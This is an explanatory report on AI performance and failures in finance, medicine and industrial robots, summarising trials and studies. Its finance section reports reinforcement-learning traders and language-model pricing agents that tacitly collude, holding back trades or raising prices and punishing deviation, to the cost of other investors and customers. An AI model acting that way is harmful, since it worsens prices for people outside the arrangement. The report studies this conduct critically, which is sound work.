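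In an invented example with the same structure, an asset is worth $1.20 more than its price, and every 100 shares bought raise the price by $0.10. If the two traders compete, each buys 400 shares, the price rises by $0.80, and each makes $0.40 a share, or $160. If both hold back and buy only 300, the price rises by $0.60 and each makes $180. But if one buys 450 while the other stays at 300, the first makes $202.50 and the second only $135. The traders will therefore keep holding back only if something discourages cheating.

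Dou's team ran 1,000 sessions, each until the programs had kept the same strategies for a million periods. When there was little random trading, the programs earned about 10% more than competing traders would, which is roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel could make. The researchers then disturbed the price. The programs ignored a small disturbance, but after a larger one both traded aggressively for about two periods before returning to smaller orders. In the example, cheating would gain a trader $22.50 once and then lose it $20 in each of the next two periods.

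With a lot of random trading, the price no longer reveals what the other trader did, so punishment cannot work. Profits stayed above the competitive level anyway, because of what the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a program correctly estimates that a large order is worth 10 on average and a small one 8. Ignoring future profits, an unlucky loss of 300 lowers its estimate for the large order to 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 300 = 6.9. The program now prefers the small order and rarely tries the large one again, so it doesn't find out that the loss was bad luck. A lucky profit would raise the estimate, but the program would then keep choosing the large order, and later results would correct the estimate. Both programs end up trading too cautiously, and each earns more because the other does.

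In both kinds of market, prices reflected the assets' true value less accurately, and other investors found it harder to trade without moving the price.

### Would this happen in a real market?

The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which is between three and 8,500 years at one decision per second during American trading hours. Hao Yang, who discussed the research at a workshop, doubted that real traders could train for that long. In his slides, Yang (2025) also asked whether firms would have enough data and noted that market conditions keep changing. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds already train execution programs in simulated markets, which solves the problem of time. But the two programs in the study learned by trading against each other, whereas rival firms train separately and would each have to guess how the other's program behaves.

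More recent work weakens the objection about time. Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of neural-network programs, each of which had to sell 100 shares in ten steps. After 40,000 practice rounds, or 400,000 steps, all ten pairs had lower costs than competing sellers would. When the researchers forced one program to make the first trade of a plan that would have paid off against an unresponsive rival, the other program sold faster and more than cancelled the gain. However, the researchers had set random price changes almost to zero, so each program could infer its rival's sales from the price, whereas real prices move for many other reasons.

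The programs may also have been too similar. In a version from March 2025, Dou and colleagues gave all traders the same algorithm and settings and described the study as a proof of concept. They later also tried different learning rates. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested the effect of differences between language-model agents that set prices for competing sellers. Two identical, patient agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. With unequal access to data the rise was 7%, and with five agents it was 3%. But three agents raised prices by 36%, and pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference. Collusion may be harder in securities markets, because traders usually cannot see each other's orders the way shops can see each other's prices. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning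 for Market Making*, report that simulated market makers with different aims competed without colluding.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and these trading programs have none. The distinction matters legally, since liability mostly depends on communication or intent, but it matters less to other investors, who get worse prices with or without an agreement.

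Nobody has yet settled the question with real trades. Goldstein (2026), in slides for an ECB forum, says such analysis is not readily available because data are limited. The slides also describe newer simulations in which programs that plan ahead create price bubbles together and then sell, causing crash-like falls.

### When many firms use similar models

Firms can also act alike without any strategy. Suppose that three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of reliable applicants. If their errors are independent, all three reject only 0.1% of reliable applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they use the same model and data, all three reject the same 10%. Each lender's own tests would give the same result in both cases, so no single firm can detect the problem by checking its own model.

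Errors shared by many traders can move market prices. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a market can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are naive, but this argument depends on their errors being independent. If many programs misread the same news and sell, the falling price may lead others to sell too.

Firms are becoming more dependent on shared suppliers. Outside companies provided a third of AI uses in British finance in 2024, up from 17% in 2022, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. The UK government's plan says that banks have little choice but to rely on a few global AI and cloud companies, so an outage or security breach at one of them could affect many banks at once. Two banks that use the same language model may still give it different data and instructions, which makes their decisions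 less alike, but the size of this effect is hard to measure without comparing decisions across firms.

### Language-model agents

Language models entered finance later than the other three uses. Foundation models made up 17% of AI uses in the 2024 British survey. By October 2026 the Swiss bank UBS had given employees more than 12,700 personal AI agents, according to Noto, while JPMorgan Chase restricted outside agents' access to its systems because of security concerns.

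An agent that pays bills or buys goods for a customer can lose money directly, whereas an assistant that summarises a report leaves the decision to its reader. The British plan reports that firms are unsure who is liable for an agent's payment and what counts as the customer's consent, and they worry about fraud. Existing fraud detectors may also work less well on agents' purchases, because they were trained on people's spending habits and an agent may shop at unusual hours or from a data centre.

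Many people already ask general chatbots about money. The Mills Review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which the plan cites, found that about 26% of people trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Only about 9% of UK adults get regulated advice. Someone who loses money by following a general chatbot's advice has no formal route to compensation, and the loss may never appear in any record of AI failures. The plan recommends that the industry set up a voluntary store of AI incidents and near misses, which would at least collect the cases that firms notice.

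Language models have also traded with real money. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1 in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22%, DeepSeek's model made a small profit, and the other four lost money, with GPT-5 losing more than 60%. These models are now a year old, and each had a single run of just over two weeks, which is far too short to separate skill from luck. A trader who beats the market by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with yearly results that typically vary by 20 points, needs about 16 years of results before the average is twice its standard error, a common minimum for ruling out chance.

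## How does AI work and fail in medicine?

A clinic may never learn whether a treatment worked, unlike a lender, who eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. Many patients with a cough or a fever get better whatever anyone prescribes. Researchers who test medical AI therefore often measure earlier results, such as the number of cancers found or doctors' opinions of a treatment plan, but these can improve without patients getting healthier.

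Clinicians and patients use four kinds of AI. Image readers analyse X-rays and other scans, but a radiologist still decides what to report. These tools are usually authorised by a regulator as medical devices. Risk-alert tools run inside a hospital's record system, update each patient's risk score as new measurements arrive, and notify staff when the score passes a threshold. Language models for clinicians process consultation notes or a typed question and suggest a diagnosis or treatment. Chatbots advise patients directly, so no clinician sees the advice before the patient acts on it.

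### Mammograms: the MASAI trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. Researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women either to this double reading or to reading supported by Transpara 1.7, a commercial program that scores each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that in the Transpara group, two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 and one read the rest. The radiologists in this group could also use the program's findings.

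About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. With two readers for the rest, the average examination needed about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings instead of 2. That is 45% fewer, close to the 44% reduction the trial reported.

Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the ratio as 1.29, with a 95% interval of 1.09 to 1.51, and no significant increase in false positives. But some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not always a benefit.

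Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a clear mammogram, are a better measure. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not noticeably worse, and it did, but the 12% reduction could be due to chance. AI support also found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers. Most of the others would presumably have appeared at a later screening or not at all. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers the benefit real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

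A newer version of the software may not reduce interval cancers further. In Norwegian records, Transpara 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%.

The gain also depends on how a screening programme uses the software. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI raised cancer detection by only about 4%. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection by 13.8%.

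### Epic's sepsis alert

Hundreds of American hospitals had access to Epic's sepsis alert before outsiders published a large test of it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one in 2021, using records of 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The alert went off in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

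The alert also added little to what clinicians already knew. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the alert to their hospital. In 2022 it released a new version that relied less on antibiotic orders and used a different definition of sepsis, and it advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. In 2024 a Michigan team showed that the original model's measured accuracy depended heavily on which predictions were counted. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the team counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for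 sepsis, and 53%, barely better than guessing, when they counted only those made before the first order for a blood culture.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In early 2024 Penda gave the officers a language model they could consult by clicking a button, but they used it in only about 60% of visits. The next version, AI Consult, checks every visit automatically.

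*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software works. When a clinical officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model has instructions that include Kenyan guidelines and examples of good responses, but no extra medical training. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion, on average in under three seconds. Green means no concern, and yellow shows a bell icon that the officer may ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

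The 2025 study covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly chose about half of the officers at each clinic to have the tool. Physicians then rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, which implies that the raters saw such errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

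In the first month, officers who saw the alerts left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Penda then sped up the software, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their peers, and the rate fell to 20%. The officers also began to make fewer mistakes before any alert appeared, which is some evidence that such tools do not weaken clinicians' own skills, at least over a few weeks.

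The study's biggest weakness is that the physician raters could see only what the officers had written. AI Consult encourages longer notes, so the officers who used it may have looked more careful than they were. The other main weakness is that OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Two physicians rating the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

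In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' reports can also be misleading. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

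### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether AI Consult helped patients. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as when a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or had suffered from a missed diagnosis.

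Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). On these raw figures, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment, the odds were 23% lower with it (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The likely explanation is that the two groups attended different clinics, although Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss this. They assigned officers, not patients, and the average clinic had only about six officers. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics than at others, the raw totals partly compare clinics instead of treatments. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

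| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 failures in 1,000 patients (3%) | 16 in 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 in 400 (0.75%) | 10 in 1,000 (1%) |
| Total | 33 in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 in 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in both clinics but looks worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic with more failures. The trial's statistical model allowed for differences between clinics and between officers, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate. The model's estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than 14 separate results would be, because the method pulls the clinics' results towards one another.

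Even so, the adjusted result does not show that the tool works, because the interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

The trial was too small to settle the matter because the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The usual formula shows what a smaller effect would have required:

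patients per group = 1.5 × 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, and the 1.5 is the team's allowance for similarities between patients of the same officer. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% requires about 7,000 patients in total, before allowing for dropouts. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%, close to what the trial estimated, requires about 32,000.

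Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group. Reviewers attributed none of these events to AI Consult. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* notes that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and admissions. If a harm occurs in one patient in 2,000, there is about a 10% chance that a group of 4,693 patients will contain no cases. A harm that rare could still affect many people at Penda, which records around 400,000 visits a year.

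Family physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the visits again preferred the notes written with AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But officers in both groups prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about equally often (76% with the tool and 79% without), and they did not manage high blood pressure significantly differently either. Care may therefore have changed less than the better notes suggest. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient and the model cost $0.04, which left a small saving.

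Better decisions might also not show up in the outcome because the failure rate was low. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Many of the errors probably made no difference within two weeks because the illness passed anyway.

### What officers did with the alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the model's advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92% in total. They considered it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 cases and were neutral about the other 40. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

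The physicians thought the officer's decision to follow or ignore the advice was justified in only 284 cases, or 28.4%. Officers rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases and followed it fully in 195, so at least 289 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have involved partly followed advice. For example, an officer might have ordered the test that the model suggested but kept an unnecessary prescription.

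The review therefore provides little evidence that clinicians will reliably keep the good advice and discard the bad. It also covered only cases where the model raised a serious concern, so it cannot show how often AI Consult displayed green when something was wrong. In the 2025 study, safety reports described three patients whose problems the tool missed, including one who took a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

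An alert also helps only if the clinician sees it. During the first month of that study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The software did not yet display red alerts reliably, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

### A second opinion in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied health workers at two clinics in Kano. The workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model, which the researchers do not name. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, so the advice could be judged on more than notes. Later the physician compared the two plans without being told which was which.

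The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The physicians saw much less improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered this by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%.

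The feedback had mixed effects on laboratory testing. Health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that last case, the model had advised checking the test result before treating, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. The workers also added 27 tests for anaemia, of which only one (3.7%) was positive. The study's own broader screening found anaemia in 11% of patients, so the model was poor at identifying whom to test.

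Academic physicians who read the written plans of 59 patients found errors in 63% of the original plans and 16 percentage points fewer after the revisions, but the physicians who had treated those patients saw no significant change. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, which the model often recommended that health workers treat. The academics may have known more about its long-term risks, or the treating physicians may have had good reasons to doubt that a particular patient would benefit. AI Consult's most favourable results had also come from reviewers reading notes, so this disagreement is a reason to be careful with the Kenyan error rates.

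The health workers did little to screen out the model's poor suggestions. About 53% of all its suggestions would have brought a plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those the health workers followed. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the suggestions and treated the physician's plan as the standard, although physicians also make mistakes. Their study could not measure effects on health because every patient received the physician's treatment.

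### Chatbots that advise patients

OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). In a survey cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of Americans who use AI for health information said a major reason was to find out whether they needed a doctor.

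A model can name the right condition when tested alone and still fail to help the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

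Users often left out important details and did not always pick up the right suggestion when the model made it. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is too large for us to predict much about how users will fare from tests of a model alone.

ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT that can read users' medical records, launched on 7 January 2026. Within days, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or whether a friend offered reassurance. ChatGPT Health ran on a model called gpt-5-mini thinking. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

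Those 64 responses came from two medical problems. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and of a dangerous diabetes complication in 5 of 32. It made no such errors in 128 responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies, so the 52% is a poor estimate of how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general. The asthma result is still worrying. In one answer, the chatbot identified an early sign of failing breathing and then explained why it need not be urgent.

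OpenAI replied that people normally use the product in a conversation with follow-up questions. The test had banned such questions and required a single letter from A to D. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six other models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 families. The models underestimated 17% of the emergencies in the original format and 50% when they answered in their own words. All of the free-text errors were advice to seek care the same day, which the graders counted as "within 24–48 hours" because the scale has no letter for same-day care. The study did not test ChatGPT Health itself, but its results show that the format alone can greatly change the error rate.

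ChatGPT Health's suicide safeguard failed in a way that the format does not explain. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal laboratory results to the same case.

Later models did better on a different set of cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots with questions about breathing problems. Out of 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11. Users can't rely on a chatbot's confidence to spot such errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 missed emergencies, and in every one the chatbot rated its confidence as high.

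There is much less evidence about what happens to patients afterwards. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of AI tools that help patients decide where to seek care, found no reports of the tools causing serious harm. But in one of the studies it reviewed, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. The tool's records alone don't show whether each of these patients ignored good advice or didn't need to go.

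## How does AI work and fail in industrial robots?

A factory can usually tell within seconds whether a robot has done its job by checking that the part is in the right place, while hospitals and lenders wait much longer for their results. But a robot can train only as fast as its motors move, it wears out and breaks things while it learns, and an arm strong enough to lift a car part can injure anyone it hits.

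### Programmed and learned movement

An engineer programs a conventional industrial robot with a series of positions, and the robot repeats them to within a fraction of a millimetre. The simplest ones have no cameras, so the factory has to bring every part to the same spot. If a part arrives 3 cm to the left, the gripper misses it. A fence keeps people away, and opening the gate stops the robot.

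A robot with a learned policy uses camera images and readings from its joints to work out its next movement many times a second, so it can reach for a part wherever the part lies. But its path differs each time, so nobody can check every path in advance. A change in lighting, which would not affect a robot without cameras, can also send it to the wrong place.

A factory can use AI-controlled and conventional robots on the same job. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, humanoid robots from the American company Figure AI took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and laid them on a fixture, and a conventional robot then welded them (Assembly Magazine, 2025). The fixture holds the parts in a known position, so the welding robot can follow a fixed program.

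### Practice in a simulator

Engineers can train a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. They build a computer model of the arm, the gripper and the objects, and choose a reward, such as 1 for placing a part in the right slot. They then train the policy on thousands of simulated robots at once, much faster than real time, and copy it to a real robot.

That last step can fail because a simulated factory, unlike a simulated chessboard, only approximates the real one. A policy can come to depend on details of the simulation that differ from the real factory. Engineers call these differences the gap between simulation and reality.

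Friction is a simple example. A gripper with two fingers holds an object if

2 × μ × F ≥ m × g

where μ is the friction coefficient, F the force of each finger, m the object's mass and g the acceleration of gravity, about 9.8 m/s². A part of 0.5 kg with μ = 0.5 needs 4.9 newtons from each finger. If the real part is slightly oily and μ is only 0.3, it needs 8.2 newtons. A policy that learned to squeeze with 6 newtons would never drop the simulated part and would always drop the real one.

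Contact is harder to model than free movement because forces change abruptly when two surfaces touch, and soft materials also change shape. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots that separate pieces of fabric in garment factories. Too much force distorts the cloth, and too little fails to pick it up. Under real lighting, parts also have reflections and shadows that simulated images may lack. Delay causes errors in position. If a gripper moves at 0.5 metres a second and the policy uses an image 0.1 seconds old, the gripper is already 5 cm from where the image shows it.

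Engineers can measure the real robot and correct the simulator, but they can't measure everything. They therefore also vary the simulator, a method known as domain randomisation. Each practice run uses different values for friction, mass, delay, lighting and so on, and training looks for the policy π with the best average result:

maximise the average of R(π, ξ) over settings ξ drawn from a chosen range

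R is the total reward and ξ is one set of values. If friction varies between 0.3 and 0.7 in the example above, a policy has to squeeze with at least 8.2 newtons to succeed every time, which is also enough to hold the oily part.

In 2018, OpenAI measured the effect of varying the simulator during training, using a robot hand that turned a block to requested positions. The researchers counted how many turns in a row the hand managed, up to 50, before it dropped the block or got stuck. On the real hand, a policy trained without variation averaged 1.1 turns over ten trials, and one trained with it averaged 18.8. The second policy managed about 43 turns in simulation, so varying the simulator reduced the gap between simulated and real performance but did not eliminate it.

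A wider range also has drawbacks. The firmer grip may crush a delicate part, and a policy that must allow for long delays will tend to move slowly. Variation also does not help with something the simulator leaves out, such as a cable that catches on a sheet of paper.

### Learning from demonstrations

The other main method, imitation learning, does not use a simulator. People steer a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the commands. A model then learns to produce the same commands in similar situations.

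Vision-language-action models have attracted the most attention since 2023. They are foundation models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes their three parts: a visual encoder that converts the images into lists of numbers, a language model that combines these with an instruction such as "pick up the red block", and an action decoder that produces the commands. Many models issue a short sequence of commands from each set of images, which makes the motion smoother but also means the robot briefly acts on old information.

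Developers first train the encoder and the language model on pictures and text from the internet. They then add robot demonstrations, for example from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. In this stage, training reduces

loss = −Σ log π(a_t | o_t, l), summed over all steps t

where a_t is the command the person gave, o_t is what the robot had observed by then, and l is the instruction. If the model gives the person's command a probability of 0.8, that step adds 0.22 to the loss. With a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.30.

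The formula does not include whether the part ended up in the box. Like Neurogammon, the model learns to copy experts, and it has the weakness Tesauro suspected in such programs. A small error puts the gripper in a position that never occurred in the demonstrations, which makes the next command less reliable, and the errors build up. Developers try to prevent this by recording people as they recover from mistakes.

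### Packing bags at a Siemens factory

Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) describe this approach in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*. Their robot at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, had to take a transparent bag, containing a manual and a cable, from a pile and tuck it into a box beside a product so that the lid would close flat. The team started with two robot arms and π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the American company Physical Intelligence.

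The team began in a laboratory and found they had to change the task to suit the robot. People shake the bag to settle its contents, but the model has no memory of its earlier movements and copied repeated motions badly. The team instead had one arm lift the bag so that gravity would settle the contents, while the other arm pressed them into the box. They also fixed the box and the bin in place and added lights, which made the workstation a little more like a conventional robot's.

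The team had about two weeks at the factory. They recorded 693 demonstrations with a few neatly arranged bags, then 199 in which the bags first had to be moved into a better position, and then 1,401 with full, disordered bins. After each round they removed faulty recordings, retrained the model and tested it, continuing only if it succeeded at least 70% of the time. Another 242 demonstrations showed how to recover from failed grasps and similar mistakes. In total, they recorded 2,535 demonstrations, lasting about ten hours.

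The final success rates "did not meet expectations". Zhu and colleagues do not state them, but their breakdown of the errors implies that at most 17 of 30 attempts (57%) succeeded in one test with a bin of 30 bags. Two types of error each occurred in 7.7% of the failed attempts, which requires at least 13 failures.

In 65% of the failures across two such tests, some of the contents stayed on top of the product, either because the cameras had a poor view of them or because the hook on a cable's plug caught on the manual. In 23% of the failures, the robot picked up several bags at once because it couldn't make out their transparent edges. Better camera positions might prevent many of these errors. The study covers only one task and a short stay, so it shows how much work a first attempt takes but not how well such a model could perform at its best.

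### Tests by outsiders

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compared four robot models built by other organisations. Each learned from the same 449 demonstrations to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The operator did not know which model was running and could intervene only by pressing a safety stop.

The best models averaged about 77 seconds per item, compared with 10.5 seconds for a person who steered the same arm by remote control, so the models were the cause of the slowness, not the hardware. The models' average counts each failure as 240 seconds. A robot that moved three-quarters of the items in 20 seconds each and failed on the rest would average 75 seconds. Arkhangelskiy used each model's standard training settings, so a company that tuned one for its own task would probably do better.

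When the testers swapped the side on which the camera and the bins stood, a change that a worker would hardly notice, the share of the task that one model completed shifted by 22 percentage points.

*Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) reports similar limits from industrial tests of π0, the predecessor of π0.5. After fine-tuning, π0 succeeded in about 60% of simple grasps. When it had to place objects precisely, it missed by up to 2.2 cm and 12.4 degrees, whereas the metal parts at BMW had to be placed within 5 mm.

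### The readiness assessment of March 2026

Kube and colleagues' assessment of 324 robot foundation models, published in March 2026, was much broader but tested no robots, relying instead on what the papers about the models reported. The team drew 149 criteria from the literature on industrial robots and sorted them into eleven groups. GPT-5.1 then read each paper once for every criterion and decided whether the robot model met it, making 48,276 decisions in total. It was instructed to answer no unless the paper gave clear evidence.

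Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 scored highest, meeting 18 of the 149 criteria (12%). Most papers reported something about adapting to new tasks, but only 3.4% met at least one criterion for safety and legal compliance, and only 4.9% met at least one for real-time performance. One of the 324 models met the criterion for reacting to hazards in real time. The pattern hardly changed from year to year.

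To check the method, an expert rated three of the papers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.1 on 96.6% of the decisions. But the expert answered no in 93% of cases, so a program that always answered no would have agreed 93% of the time. GPT-5.1 missed 7 of the 31 criteria that the expert considered met, so the true scores are probably somewhat higher.

The assessment shows that a buyer can't rely on the published research for evidence about safety. A low score doesn't show that a robot is dangerous, because many of the criteria concern logging, documentation and safety equipment, which a factory could add and a research paper has little reason to discuss.

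### Robots at work in 2025 and 2026

The figures for robots in actual factories come almost entirely from the companies that built or used them.

| Robot and site | Task | Duration | Success rate | Human interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW in Spartanburg, 2025 | Loading metal parts for welding | More than 1,250 hours over 11 months | Target above 99%, result not given | Target of zero per shift, result not given |
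| Xiaomi humanoid, Xiaomi car factory, March 2026 | Installing nuts | 3 hours | 90.2% | Described as autonomous, no count given |
| Xiaomi humanoid, July 2026 | Installing nuts | Not given | 98% | Not given |
| Xiaomi humanoid, November 2026 | Sorting console side covers | One 8-hour shift | Not given | Not given |
| HMND 01 Alpha, Siemens logistics | Moving containers | More than 8 hours | Above 90% | Not given |

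Figure AI reports in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that its robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, working ten-hour shifts. At three parts per cycle, that is about 30,000 cycles, or 24 an hour. The required cycle time of 84 seconds would allow almost 43. The robots may have spent some of the hours being tested or waiting for the line, but the totals alone don't show that they kept up. The 1,250 hours are also only 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks. The forearm broke down more often than any other component of the robot, and Figure AI redesigned its electronics for the next model.

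Journalists found that the project had started more modestly than the company suggested. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until March 2025 a single robot had practised outside working hours. BMW Group (2026) later called the pilot a success and announced that the newer Figure 03 would sort parts into trolleys at the same plant. The decision to continue is some evidence that the pilot was useful, but BMW's statement does not include an error rate either.

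Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, has published more. In the first trial, its robot had to fit nuts for three hours (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* gives the cycle time as 76 seconds, so the robot ran about 142 cycles, of which about 14 failed. Four months later its success rate had risen from about 90% to 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers (TechNode, 2026). The success rate was 90% on two newer tasks, sorting console panels and folding parts bins. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out that the company gave no cycle time, number of parts or level of autonomy with the 98% figure, so the robot could have become slower or had more help.

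In November, Xiaomi said that its robot had worked an eight-hour shift for the first time, met the day's production requirements and corrected its own errors (Gasgoo, *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress*, 2026). Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) mentions doubts about how much of the work in the company's video was autonomous. A count of human interventions would resolve much of this doubt.

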